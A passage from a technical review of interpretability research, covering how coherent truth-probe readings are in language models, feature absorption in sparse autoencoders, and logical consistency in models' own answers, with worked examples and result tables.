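- A marginal belief, Σ P(H, Q = τ), takes the premise into account but relies on the model's own view of whether it is true. The sum runs over both possible truth values τ of the premise Q.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the premise, and assigns the hypothesis 0.95 if the premise is true and 0.3 if it is false. The conditional belief is 0.95 when the premise is labeled correct in the text and 0.3 when it is labeled incorrect. The marginal belief is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885 in both cases. The prior would also be 0.885 in a perfectly coherent model, but a real model may not use a relevant fact until it appears in the text.

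Schouten and colleagues define four error scores. Each divides an unwanted change in the reading by the premise effect (PE), the change that the affirmed premise produces. In the table, p(h) is the reading without a premise, and q⁺ and q⁻ are the affirmed and denied premises. The example assumes that p(h) is 0.5 and the affirmed premise raises the reading to 0.8, so PE is 0.3.

| Score | Formula | Example reading | Error |
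|---|---|---|---|
| E1, premise turned into random letters | abs(p(h; corrupted) − p(h)) / abs(PE) | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| E2, unrelated premise | abs(p(h; unrelated) − p(h)) / abs(PE) | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| E3, departure from conditional belief | max((p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, 0) | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| E4, departure from marginal belief | abs(p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)) / abs(PE) | 0.6 | 0.67 |

E1 and E2 should be 0 for every kind of belief. E3 is 0 for a conditional belief, because denying a supporting premise should not make the hypothesis more probable. E4 is 0 for a marginal belief, because what the text asserts about the premise makes no difference. E3 and E4 always add up to at least 1, so no probe can score well on both.

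### Irrelevant premises

Schouten and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning. They used two datasets, EntailmentBank, which contains school science questions with facts that support the answers, and SNLI, which contains sentences about pictures that the model cannot see.

They trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that follow an affirmed premise. For comparison, they also used the model's output probabilities for the words "correct" and "incorrect", rescaled to add up to 1. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on the science questions, at each probe's most accurate layer. The mass-mean probe's direction runs from the average false statement to the average true one.

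| Source of the reading | Accuracy with affirmed premise | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output layer | 80% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.11 |
| Logistic regression, trained without premises | 93% | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Mass-mean, trained without premises | 89% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Logistic regression, trained with premises | 96% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
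| Mass-mean, trained with premises | 89% | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |

An E1 of about 1 is a serious failure of coherence, because it means that a line of random letters moved the reading about as much, on average, as a fact that supports or contradicts the hypothesis. The low E3 and high E4 scores suggest that the probes read something closer to a conditional belief, since the readings depended strongly on whether the text affirmed or denied the premise. The researchers also found no layer where a probe ignored the premises and still did better than guessing, so these models don't seem to store prior beliefs separately.

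The high E1 is unlikely to come from a shifted threshold, which caused false violations in the earlier examples. The researchers average the reading for "the hypothesis is correct" with 1 minus the reading for "the hypothesis is incorrect", so a context that raised both readings by the same amount would leave the average unchanged.

However, the way they average the errors could exaggerate them. Suppose a real premise moves the reading for one hypothesis by 0.4 and for another by 0.02, while random letters move both by 0.04. The ratios of the random letters' effect to the real premise's effect are 0.1 and 2, which average 1.05, even though the real premise moved the readings about five times as much overall as the random letters did. Schouten and colleagues report trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values. This reduces the distortion but may not remove it.

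E2 has a further weakness on the science questions, because the "unrelated" premises are distractors that the dataset's creators had ranked as potentially relevant. For a question about why fog reduces visibility, one of them is "Clouds / dusts block visible light", which a model could reasonably treat as evidence. E1 doesn't have this weakness, because it uses random letters, and it is about as high as E2.

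Training with premises roughly halved E1 for logistic regression, from 1.04 to 0.52. The model was the same in both cases, so part of the error must come from the choice of probe. But the probes trained with premises also respond more strongly to relevant premises, which by itself lowers the ratio. Affirming a premise moved the average reading by about 0.27 for the logistic regression probe trained without premises and 0.41 for the one trained with them. Multiplying these shifts by E1 gives a rough effect of random letters of 0.28 and 0.21. For the mass-mean probe, the same calculation gives 0.14 and 0.18. Training with premises therefore seems to have made the probes much more sensitive to relevant information without greatly reducing their sensitivity to nonsense.

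Results were stranger on SNLI, where the premises describe pictures. With a logistic regression probe trained on hypotheses alone, affirming a supporting description raised the average probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.67, but denying it raised the probability to 0.75. A conditional belief should weaken after the denial, and a marginal belief should not change in either case. The wording of an SNLI hypothesis often reveals its label, and Schouten and colleagues suspect that the probe partly learned these clues.

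### Probe or model

The output layer was about as sensitive to random letters as the logistic regression probe trained without premises. Because the output layer involves no trained probe, this is good evidence that at least some of the incoherence comes from the model itself. Most probes were more accurate than the output layer and responded more to relevant premises, so the model's answers can be inconsistent even when its activations contain information that could prevent the inconsistency.

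An intervention also links the probes' directions to the model's processing. In Llama 2 13B, the researchers shifted the activations for an affirmed premise towards "false" in layers 8 to 14, then read the hypothesis with the same probe. The probability that the hypothesis was true fell by at most about ten percentage points when the premise entailed it, and rose when the premise contradicted it. Shifts of the same size had a smaller effect along the logistic regression direction than along the others.

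Ten points is about a quarter of the effect of affirming the premise in the text, so the directions seem to carry some, but probably not all, of the information that passes from premise to hypothesis. The experiment measured only probe readings, so it doesn't show that the model's answers would change.

Schouten and colleagues accept that the incoherence could come from the probes, the model or both. They think the model is the more likely source, because they used several kinds of probe and because other researchers have found that irrelevant text also worsens models' answers to questions. But all their probes are linear and read the same token, so the probes could share a fault. The researchers conclude that current truth probes do not justify attributing beliefs to language models.

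### Conditional statements and four inequalities

Dies and colleagues reach a more favourable result with 12 instruction-tuned models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They use the three-way probe described earlier, which gives each statement a probability of being true (T), false (F) or neither (N). They apply a second probe of the same type to conditional statements of the form "Given x, P" to measure how well a belief P holds up when the model considers it together with another statement x.

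The conditional follows a truth table by the logicians Cooper and Cantwell. It has the same value as P if x is true or neither true nor false, and it is neither true nor false if x is false. Four inequalities follow, and Dies and colleagues prove that the readings for x, P and the conditional could come from one joint distribution exactly when all four hold. The last column gives the range over all models and three subjects (cities, medicines and word meanings).

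| Inequality | Reason | Pairs that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| T(given x, P) ≤ T(P) | The conditional is true only when P is true | 2% to 13% |
| F(given x, P) ≤ F(P) | The conditional is false only when P is false | 45% to 94% |
| F(x) ≤ N(given x, P) | The conditional is neither whenever x is false | 3% to 32% |
| N(given x, P) ≤ N(P) + F(x) | The conditional is neither only when P is neither or x is false | 68% to 97% |

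Almost any measurement would fail a test of exact coherence, so the share of exactly coherent pairs mentioned earlier, at most 0.21%, is weaker evidence against the probes than it seems. The last two inequalities require the conditional's "neither" value to lie between F(x) and F(x) + N(P). The researchers test only statements P that the probe classifies as true, so N(P) is often tiny. If F(x) is 0.02 and N(P) is 0.01, the value has to lie between 0.02 and 0.03. Ordinary measurement noise would usually push it outside that range.

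The distance to the nearest coherent readings is more informative. Its median was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings, and Dies and colleagues call the readings approximately coherent. But the distance is a root-mean-square average over nine numbers, so it can be small even when the readings conflict substantially. Suppose the readings (T, F, N) are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for P and (0.97, 0.01, 0.02) for x. If the reading for the conditional is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the distance is about 0.017. If it is (0.70, 0.15, 0.15), the distance is about 0.066. The medians for medicines and word meanings are therefore compatible with support for P falling by more than 20 points when a condition is added that should make almost no difference.

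The choice of pairs also makes the coherence test easier to pass. The condition x is always a statement that the probe classifies as true or neither, so under the truth table the conditional should nearly always have the same value as P. A probe that responded only to P would therefore come very close to satisfying all four inequalities. Cases with a false x, where the condition really matters, appear in the training data but not in the coherence test.

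The inequalities also apply to any two statements, related or not, so they don't test whether the readings for "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is in Sweden" exclude each other. Dies and colleagues point out that passing the test would not show that all of a model's readings are consistent as a whole, because it treats each pair separately.

### Training labels built on the same logic

The researchers labelled the conditional statements for training from the values of x and P, using the same truth table that yields the inequalities. They took 6,750 combinations of training statements, balanced over the nine possible pairs of values. If a probe learned these labels perfectly, its readings would be coherent even if the model had no notion of a conditional. How close the readings come to coherence therefore partly measures how well the probe learned its labels.

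The labels can't account for all of the probe's coherence. The test statements involve cities, medicines and words that do not appear in training, so the probe has to pick up something about the truth of new statements. The type of probe also matters, since with the same labels, another maximum-margin probe came about as close to coherence, while the mass-mean probe was generally further away.

Training a probe on a different truth table would help separate the two explanations. In Bruno de Finetti's version, the conditional is neither true nor false whenever its condition x is neither. Nearly half the conditions in the tests on cities are of this kind, so the two tables often give the conditional different values. If a probe trained on de Finetti's table came equally close to satisfying his version of the inequalities, the coherence would come mainly from the labels. This test would apply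 the idea of a control task to logical relations.

The same study also estimated conditional probabilities by probing statements of the form "x and P" instead of conditionals. When the researchers reversed the order to "P and x" and trained a new probe, the estimates changed, by amounts that varied considerably between models. The two forms mean the same thing, so coherent estimates would agree. Dies and colleagues treat the difference as a side effect of measurement, because a language model produces different activations for different word orders.

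There is some evidence that the readings reflect the models' behaviour. The researchers define a belief's stability as the share of conditions under which its support stays above a threshold. They paired beliefs with almost equal support but different stability, then challenged the models three times with prompts such as "Are you sure about that?". In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, confidence in the answer changed more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. The effects were often small, and the 95% interval lay entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36. Since the challenges were nothing like the probe's training data, the labels alone probably don't explain the overall pattern.

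### Opposite statements about harm

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) pair harmful statements about social groups with safe ones, attach "Yes" and "No" to each, and train a CCS probe on the results. The probe gives four readings per pair: s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one. Two metrics measure whether these readings are consistent with one another.

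Polar consistency checks whether accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other:

PC = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] · sign(s⁺ − h⁺) · sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

The best value is 0. A negative value means that the probe favours the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other. The contradiction index estimates how likely the probe is to accept both statements or reject both:

CI = s⁺ · h⁺ + s⁻ · h⁻

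In an example from the study, the readings are 0.92 and 0.08 for the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 for the harmful one. PC is then about 0.001 and CI about 0.17, both close to ideal. Swapping the two statements would leave both metrics unchanged, so they can't show whether a model favours the safe statement or the harmful one.

The contradiction index also penalises uncertainty. Readings of 0.6 and 0.4 for the safe statement and 0.4 and 0.6 for the harmful one are coherent, but they give an index of 0.48. Some of the pairs, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", are not negations of each other, so rejecting both would be mistaken but not contradictory.

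The study's control is more convincing. In one dataset, the two statements in a pair differ by the word "not". The researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which keeps the form of the sentence but removes the opposition. For the larger models among the 16 tested, this changed PC by 0.27 and CI by 0.32 on average. Switching between negated and reworded pairs changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. The metrics therefore depend much more on the opposition in meaning than on how it is worded.

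A probe that detected only the word "not" would not produce this result, because the word appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones. A probe for tone might, since harmful statements are usually more hostile. Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the readings as beliefs, but a tone probe would be separating hostile sentences from friendly ones, not false from true.

### Why the results are hard to compare

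Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, apply all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for a belief. They train linear probes on the activations passed between layers and on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior, but coherence was only moderate. The researchers measured coherence partly by training probes on one dataset and testing them on another, so a probe that transfers poorly could lower the result even if the model is coherent.

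"Moderate" coherence here and "approximate" coherence in Dies and colleagues' study are measured on different scales. One way to compare the scales is to see what score a useless probe would get on each, such as a probe that gives every statement the same middling value.

| Study | Measure | Perfect score | Score of a constant reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Still no lie detector for LLMs* | Accuracy on negated statements | 100% | 50% |
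| *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | AUC on negated and combined statements | 1 | 0.5 |
| Schouten and colleagues | Effect of irrelevant premises relative to relevant ones | 0 | Undefined |
| Dies and colleagues | Distance to coherent readings | 0 | 0 |
| Sadiekh and colleagues | Polar consistency | 0 | 0 |
| Sadiekh and colleagues | Contradiction index | 0 | 0.5 |

Two of the measures would give the useless probe a perfect score. The first two would not, but they measure whether a probe separates true from false, which it can do without being coherent. A small distance to coherent readings and a high AUC therefore indicate different properties, and neither can confirm or refute the other.

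The findings appear to conflict most sharply over the effect of context. Schouten and colleagues found that random letters could change a probe's reading about as much as a relevant fact, whereas Dies and colleagues found that adding a condition usually left the readings fairly close to coherent. Differences in training may explain much of this. Dies and colleagues trained their conditional probe on thousands of examples in which the label depended on P alone unless x was false, which in effect taught it to ignore most conditions. Schouten and colleagues trained their probes either without premises or with only relevant ones, so nothing in training taught them to ignore irrelevant text.

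*Probing the Geometry of Truth* also found that misleading context had little effect on the probes. When the prompt for a multiple-choice question contained five worked examples, the probes did almost equally well whether all five were correct or three were wrong. But this result mainly reflects how well the probes ranked right answers above wrong ones. The ranking would have stayed the same even if the wrong examples had lowered the readings for both by the same amount.

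Results also differ on whether larger models are more coherent. Probes carried over to negation better in more capable Llama models, and Sadiekh and colleagues found more consistent metrics in larger ones. In Schouten and colleagues' tests, the larger model had no consistent advantage. For logistic regression trained without premises, E1 on the science questions was 1.80 for Llama 2 13B and 1.04 for the 7B version. Two models from one family are too few to establish a trend. The findings are also compatible, since a larger model may separate true from false statements more cleanly while probe readings still shift when irrelevant text precedes a statement.

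## Whether sparse autoencoder features respect containment

Most of the probes so far look for a concept that a researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns its own concepts, called features. There are often tens of thousands of them, and researchers name each one afterwards from the inputs that activate it. These features often break containment because the training loss is lower when they break it than when they obey it.

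### Why silence is cheaper

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a network's activations x into a long list of feature values f. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one vector for each active feature, scaled by its value:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so a feature is either silent or active to some degree. Training needs no labels. It adjusts the weights to minimise

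loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The other term adds λ to the loss for each unit of feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to describe every input with few features. Researchers want few active features because short descriptions are easier to interpret.

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) uses India and Asia to illustrate the problem. Suppose a language model represents "Asia" with a vector of length 1 and adds a second vector, at right angles to the first, when the text is about India. The activations for India are then the sum of the two vectors. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calculates an autoencoder's loss on such an input.

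| Vector of the "India" feature | "Asia" fires at | "India" fires at | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1 | 1 | 2λ |
| India + ½ Asia | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5λ |
| India + Asia | 0 | 1 | λ |

All three rows reconstruct the input exactly, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lowest in the last row. The "Asia" feature remains because it is still needed for texts about Asia in general, but it stops activating on texts about India. If 5% of inputs are about India and another 20% are about Asia in general, the average penalty falls from 0.30λ to 0.25λ.

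Many autoencoders fix the length of every decoder vector at 1. The combined vector has length √2, so the "India" feature would then have to fire at about 1.41, which still gives a smaller penalty than 2. Top-K autoencoders have no penalty and keep only the k highest feature values for each input. Training them also favors turning "Asia" off, because that frees a place for a feature that reduces the error elsewhere.

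The readings are now 1 for "India" and 0 for "Asia", the largest possible violation of containment. Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption. In feature splitting, by contrast, narrower features completely replace the broad one. If an autoencoder has separate features for commas and full stops but none for punctuation, there is no broader reading to check.

### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the autoencoder's latent for the broader feature did not fire on inputs where the narrower one was active. If the broader feature's strength varied between inputs, its latent sometimes still fired on those inputs, but at 0.22 instead of 1. Absorption also appeared when the narrower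 feature occurred without the broader one 5% of the time, though the broader feature's latent then fell only to 0.67.

To look for absorption in a real model, the researchers chose a concept that can be labeled with certainty, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded its activations at the word. As a reference, they trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They compared these probes with features from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders.

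No autoencoder performed as well as the probes. In one autoencoder, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", which the probe classified correctly. Feature 1085, which otherwise seemed to mean just the word "short", fired instead. Its vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the cosine for feature 6510. But it fired about five times as strongly as feature 6510 does on other words, so it contributed roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction.

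Two interventions showed that the model uses this contribution. Setting feature 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but it had almost no effect once the researchers had removed the probe's direction from the feature's vector. The activations therefore contained the information that "short" starts with S, and this information affected the answer, even though the feature for words starting with S did not activate.

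The absorption rate counts such cases as a share of the words that the probe classifies correctly. A word counts if all the main features for its letter are inactive and one other feature clearly has the largest effect on the answer. That feature's vector must also have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction. Every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed some absorption. The rate was higher for autoencoders with more features and for those that allowed fewer to be active at once. Chanin and colleagues think the rate is an underestimate, because it ignores cases where the main features fire weakly or several features share the absorbed direction.

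### Containment between sets of inputs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define absorption without reference to probes or interventions. They treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. If every A is a B, absorption occurs when

P(input is an A, and the feature for B is silent) > 0

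This definition requires only a violation of containment, which makes it convenient but very broad. A feature for "Asia" that missed a few texts about India at random would meet it, even if no other feature had taken over. In the researchers' own measurements across autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues' absorption rate correlated at only 0.15 with the share of inputs the broader feature missed, but at 0.95 with the share it missed and another feature took over.

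Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on about 169,000 tokens from the first-letter task, where containment is certain because every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s". To represent each prefix, they chose the feature that was active on the fewest inputs while still covering 70% of the words with that prefix. In only 0.8% of 58,104 nested pairs of prefixes were the inputs for the longer prefix's feature a strict subset of those for the shorter prefix's feature.

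That figure overstates the failure, because in 39% of the pairs both prefixes led to the same feature, so the rule holds trivially. The real violations are the 29% of pairs in which neither feature's set contained the other. Features for weekdays also mostly lay outside the feature for "time", so the problem isn't confined to spelling.

The test also showed that, unlike in the India example, the features that absorb a parent often don't represent subordinate concepts. In one autoencoder, the feature closest to "starts with s" missed 682 words that do. For 306 of them, a feature for the fragment "st" fired instead, but this feature also fired on "estanding", which doesn't start with s. In nearly all cases of absorption, the two features fired on overlapping sets of words, and neither set contained the other.

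Allowing more features to be active reduced absorption. The broader feature fired on 41% of the narrower feature's inputs at first, then 91%, and finally 99%. By the last stage, however, it also responded to unrelated things, so it satisfied containment partly because it had become less specific.

### When parent and children collapse

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" differently, to mean that an autoencoder stores only the direction that a family of concepts shares and drops the separate members. Their example is a text that involves apples, bananas and pears at once. Each fruit's vector is the sum of a common "fruit" vector of length 1 and a part of its own with length α, and all these parts are at right angles to each other. In this model, each active feature adds a penalty of λ to the autoencoder's loss, however strongly it fires.

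Three separate fruit features cost 3λ and rebuild the activations exactly. A single "fruit" feature that fires at 3 costs only λ, but it loses the three individual parts, which adds an error of 3α². The single feature is cheaper when

λ + 3α² < 3λ, or λ > 1.5α²

With k active children, a single feature gives a lower loss than separate features when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). This boundary is 2α² for two children and falls towards α² as k grows. For example, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, three separate features give a loss of 1.2 and the single feature gives 1.15. With one active child, the single feature never gives a lower loss, because λ + α² is more than λ. The text about India has one active child, so this kind of collapse would not happen there, but Chanin's kind would.

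The two kinds also have opposite effects on a containment check. When the "Asia" feature doesn't fire on India, the check fails. When only the "fruit" feature remains, the rule "if apple, then fruit" can't fail, because no apple feature fires. An autoencoder could therefore pass the check after losing every specific concept, much as the chemistry classifier reduced its violations by dropping narrow classes.

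In artificial data, the boundary was accurate to within 15% in all 30 settings, but this check mostly confirmed the algebra because it compared the losses of the same two strategies. Autoencoders trained on such data are a better test, and they switched strategies close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

To test real language, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues used Pythia-160m, a small open model, and families of words from WordNet. They preregistered a test of how often members of a family share the same strongest feature. The theory required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between this rate and the estimated boundary, but the result was +0.41. They traced much of this to family size, because members of small families share a feature more often by chance.

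They then used 50 families to develop a new measure, which is how closely the autoencoder's vectors match the family's common direction, minus the average match for the individual members. This difference should be smaller for families with a high boundary, so the correlation should again be negative. They then applied the measure to new families without changing the procedure.

| Layer | Correlation, first 50 families | Correlation, new families | Number of new families |
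|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.68 | −0.61 | 75 |
| 11 | −0.93 | −0.91 | 41 |

As a control, they replaced each family's members with random words from other families. None of 500 such groupings produced a correlation as strong as the real one (p = 0.002), so the result depends on grouping words by meaning.

The result is less informative about the formula itself, because the researchers had to use the family's total size in place of k, the number of children active at once, and then controlled for family size in the correlations. The remaining variation is mostly in α, so the test supports the idea that an autoencoder is more likely to merge similar concepts but hardly tests the factor k/(k − 1). The test also covers only one small model, and the researchers used a slightly different measure for each layer, which they chose after seeing the first families.

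### Parents of everything

Researchers usually look for hierarchies among unlabelled features by measuring activation coverage, the share of one feature's activations on which another feature is also active. If "Asia" is active nearly every time "India" is, they take "Asia" to be the parent. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tree SAE* that high coverage is necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relation.

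One feature fired on 20% of all tokens, and the researchers could not identify a meaning for it. Its vector lay close to the direction along which activations vary most. It covered every activation of most of the interpretable features, so it passed as their parent. Correcting for chance would not help, because a feature that fired on a random 20% of tokens would cover only about 20% of another feature's activations. Perfect coverage is far above that, even though here it isn't evidence of a relation in meaning.

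Less frequent features can also be mistaken for parents. A feature for "weekdays", "today" and "morning" had perfect coverage of one that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was only weakly active on those political words, but the check counts any value above 0 as active.

Cao and colleagues add a condition on the vectors. They train a linear probe to detect when the child feature fires and use the probe's direction as a reference for the child concept. Both the parent's vector and the child's must align with it:

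score = min(reference · child, reference · parent)

This fits the geometric view, in which a narrow concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement. The political feature scored low as a child of the time feature, while two features for specific times scored high. But alignment alone isn't enough to identify a parent either, because the direction for "Monday" matched a feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" slightly better than the time feature. Only coverage ruled out the prefix feature as the parent.

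Containment between features can appear even when the concepts have no hierarchy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial clusters of points, none of which contained another. The features that covered an inner cluster also covered 92% to 95% of its outer neighbours, compared with 70% to 73% in the other direction. The hierarchy among the features came from the positions of the clusters and the shape of the regions that features can cover. Researchers who infer parent and child relations from features therefore need evidence of meaning besides the activations.

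### Designs that keep the parent active

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective so that nested groups of features must each reconstruct the activations on their own. The smallest group contains the first few features, each larger group includes the one before it, and the largest is the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors from all these reconstructions.

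In the earlier example, suppose the small group contains "Asia" and only the full dictionary contains "India". If both features fire on a text about India, the small group's reconstruction lacks only the India part, an error of 1. If "Asia" does not fire, the reconstruction lacks both parts, an error of 2. Absorption still lowers the sparsity penalty by λ, but it now adds 1 to the error, so it lowers the total loss only when λ is greater than 1.

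In artificial data with a known hierarchy, the standard autoencoder's parent feature was inactive when its child features fired, while the Matryoshka version's stayed active. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found much lower absorption rates than in standard designs, but reconstruction was slightly worse and training took modestly longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested design doesn't guarantee that separate training runs will find the same features.

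This improvement is compatible with HiPACE, which predicts that Matryoshka training lowers the boundary for three children from 1.5α² to α². Bussmann and colleagues measured how often a parent feature fails to activate on some of its members, whereas the HiPACE boundary marks when individual children are no longer worth representing.

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder by assigning each feature at most one parent and setting the feature to 0 whenever its parent is inactive. This guarantees perfect coverage, so coverage can't count as a result. A more informative test checks whether the parent and child vectors both rank among the five best matches for the child concept. On GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, far more pairs from the Tree SAE passed this test than pairs from other designs.

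The Tree SAE's absorption rates were about as low as those of Matryoshka autoencoders, but not zero. Its gate enforces only the relations in the tree, so if training assigns the "India" feature no parent, or the wrong one, the "Asia" feature can still fail to fire on India. The rigid structure also left more features that never fire, and some assigned parent-child pairs still failed the test of meaning.

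Choosing between such designs is hard because the usual scores are noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Only 7 of the 34 scores it examined could reliably distinguish four similar Matryoshka variants, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. The audit left out the absorption score, so it doesn't show how far small differences in absorption can be trusted.

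Chanin's audit also used artificial activations that would allow a cleaner check of containment. These activations are built from 16,384 known features, of which 10,880 form 128 trees where a child can be active only if its parent is. Because the data contain no violations of containment, any violation in an autoencoder trained on them must come from the autoencoder.

### Tool or model

There is strong evidence that absorption is a fault of the autoencoder. Absorption is expected from the training objective, and it appears in artificial data where the parent concept is always present. For the word "short", an ordinary probe found the first letter in the same activations, and the model used the probe's direction to answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the k features with the highest scores. They found that the parent feature usually had a positive score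 on the inputs it missed, but the autoencoder set it to 0 because other features scored higher.

The model itself may still violate containment in some cases. The absorption rate counts only words that the probe classified correctly, so it excludes words that both the feature and the probe missed. The detailed evidence also comes from spelling, where the right answer is easy to check. Researchers have no equally reliable reference for a concept such as deception, and an inactive feature would be poor evidence that the model isn't representing it.

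One could also argue that the feature's label is wrong, not the feature. If researchers called feature 6510 "starts with S, except 'short'", failing to activate on "short" would be consistent with its label. Zhang, Lin and colleagues lean towards this view and conclude that autoencoders reorganise human concepts instead of copying them. But relabelling makes the features much less useful, because the list of exceptions can be long and nobody knows it in advance. Relabelling also doesn't change the fact that the exceptions come from the autoencoder's training and not from how the model represents the letter S.

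Absorption doesn't explain containment failures in ordinary probes. It requires features that are trained together to reconstruct the same activations while keeping few of them active. A probe for "Asia" has its own labels and its own loss, so if its training data include texts about India, missing them raises its loss regardless of what the probe for "India" does. When two such probes violate containment, the cause must be something else, such as a misplaced threshold or unsuitable training data.

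Sparse probes are an exception if they use an autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations. A probe limited to feature 6510 misses "short" because that feature does not activate on the word. Adding feature 1085 would fix this case, but every other absorbed word may need its own feature.

Absorption is a systematic error, so rewording the input would not remove it. Other autoencoders may share it because they are also trained to activate few features at once. Chanin and colleagues could identify the error because they compared the features with a probe that was not trained this way.

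## Whether models' own answers respect these relations

Researchers can also check a language model's answers against these rules directly, without a probe or autoencoder. If a model accepts both "the yolk surrounds the shell" and "the shell surrounds the yolk", the contradiction can't come from a trained reading tool. Contradictory answers make it more plausible that similar contradictions in probe readings come from the model, as in Schouten and colleagues' comparison with the output layer. But this method has measurement problems too, because the results depend on the wording of the question and on how the researcher turns words or token probabilities into a verdict.

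### Parts of everyday things

Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) ran an early test on parts and wholes in *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?* They asked crowdworkers to sketch how the parts of 100 everyday things, such as eggs, trees and flashlights, relate to each other. The sketches used relations such as "part of", "above", "surrounds" and "requires". The researchers turned the sketches into 11,720 statements, 6,894 true and 4,826 false.

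They then asked Macaw, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, and a late version of OpenAI's GPT-3 whether each possible statement was true. The table shows how often the answers broke four kinds of constraint, counting only cases where the first part of the constraint held.

| Constraint | Example | GPT-3 | Macaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | If A is next to B, B is next to A | 66% | 30% |
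| Asymmetric | If A surrounds B, B does not surround A | 23% | 65% |
| Inverse | If A is above B, B is below A | 71% | 34% |
| Transitive | If A is inside B and B is inside C, A is inside C | 32% | 10% |
| All four | | 43% | 19% |

The models were also inaccurate. GPT-3 was right on 54% of the statements and Macaw on 59%, which is what a model would score by answering "true" every time.

The two columns differ partly because GPT-3 answered "true" only 13% of the time and Macaw 58%. If a model's answers were independent of each other, its violation rate for asymmetric relations would roughly equal its share of "true" answers. Both models' rates were higher, at 23% for GPT-3 and 65% for Macaw, so answering "true" to a statement apparently made neither model more likely to answer "false" to the reverse. For symmetric relations, independent answers would give violation rates of about 87% for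 GPT-3 and 42% for Macaw, and both models did better. Their answers seem to reflect which parts are related, but not the direction of the relation. This comparison is rough because the share of "true" answers varies between relations.

Gu and colleagues then repaired the answers with a constraint solver. They weighted each answer by the model's confidence in it, and the solver looked for the set of verdicts that kept the most total weight while obeying every constraint. Suppose a model accepts "the shell surrounds the yolk" with a confidence of 0.8 and "the yolk surrounds the shell" with 0.6. The solver rejects the second statement, unless keeping it gives a higher total once answers about other parts are counted.

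The repair removes all violations by design. It also raised accuracy to 70% for GPT-3 and 79% for Macaw, without being given any correct answers. The chemistry classifier described earlier gained nothing from satisfying more rules, but it rarely violated them to begin with. GPT-3 and Macaw violated the rules often, and the questions covered the same fact in several forms, so the solver could use the more confident answers to correct the others.

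The gain in scores overstates the number of separate facts that the solver corrected, because Gu and colleagues derived more than three quarters of the test statements from the sketches by applying the same four constraints. For example, putting a tree's trunk above its roots settles four statements at once.

### From next words to truth values

Richardson and colleagues tested 12 newer pretrained models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They used the probability that a model gives to the next word of a sentence, rather than its answers to questions. This is not the probability that the sentence is true. After "A golden retriever is a", the word "dog" shares a total probability of 1 with "breed", "friendly" and every other possible next word, so a raw probability of 0.05 for "dog" doesn't show that the model treats the statement as false.

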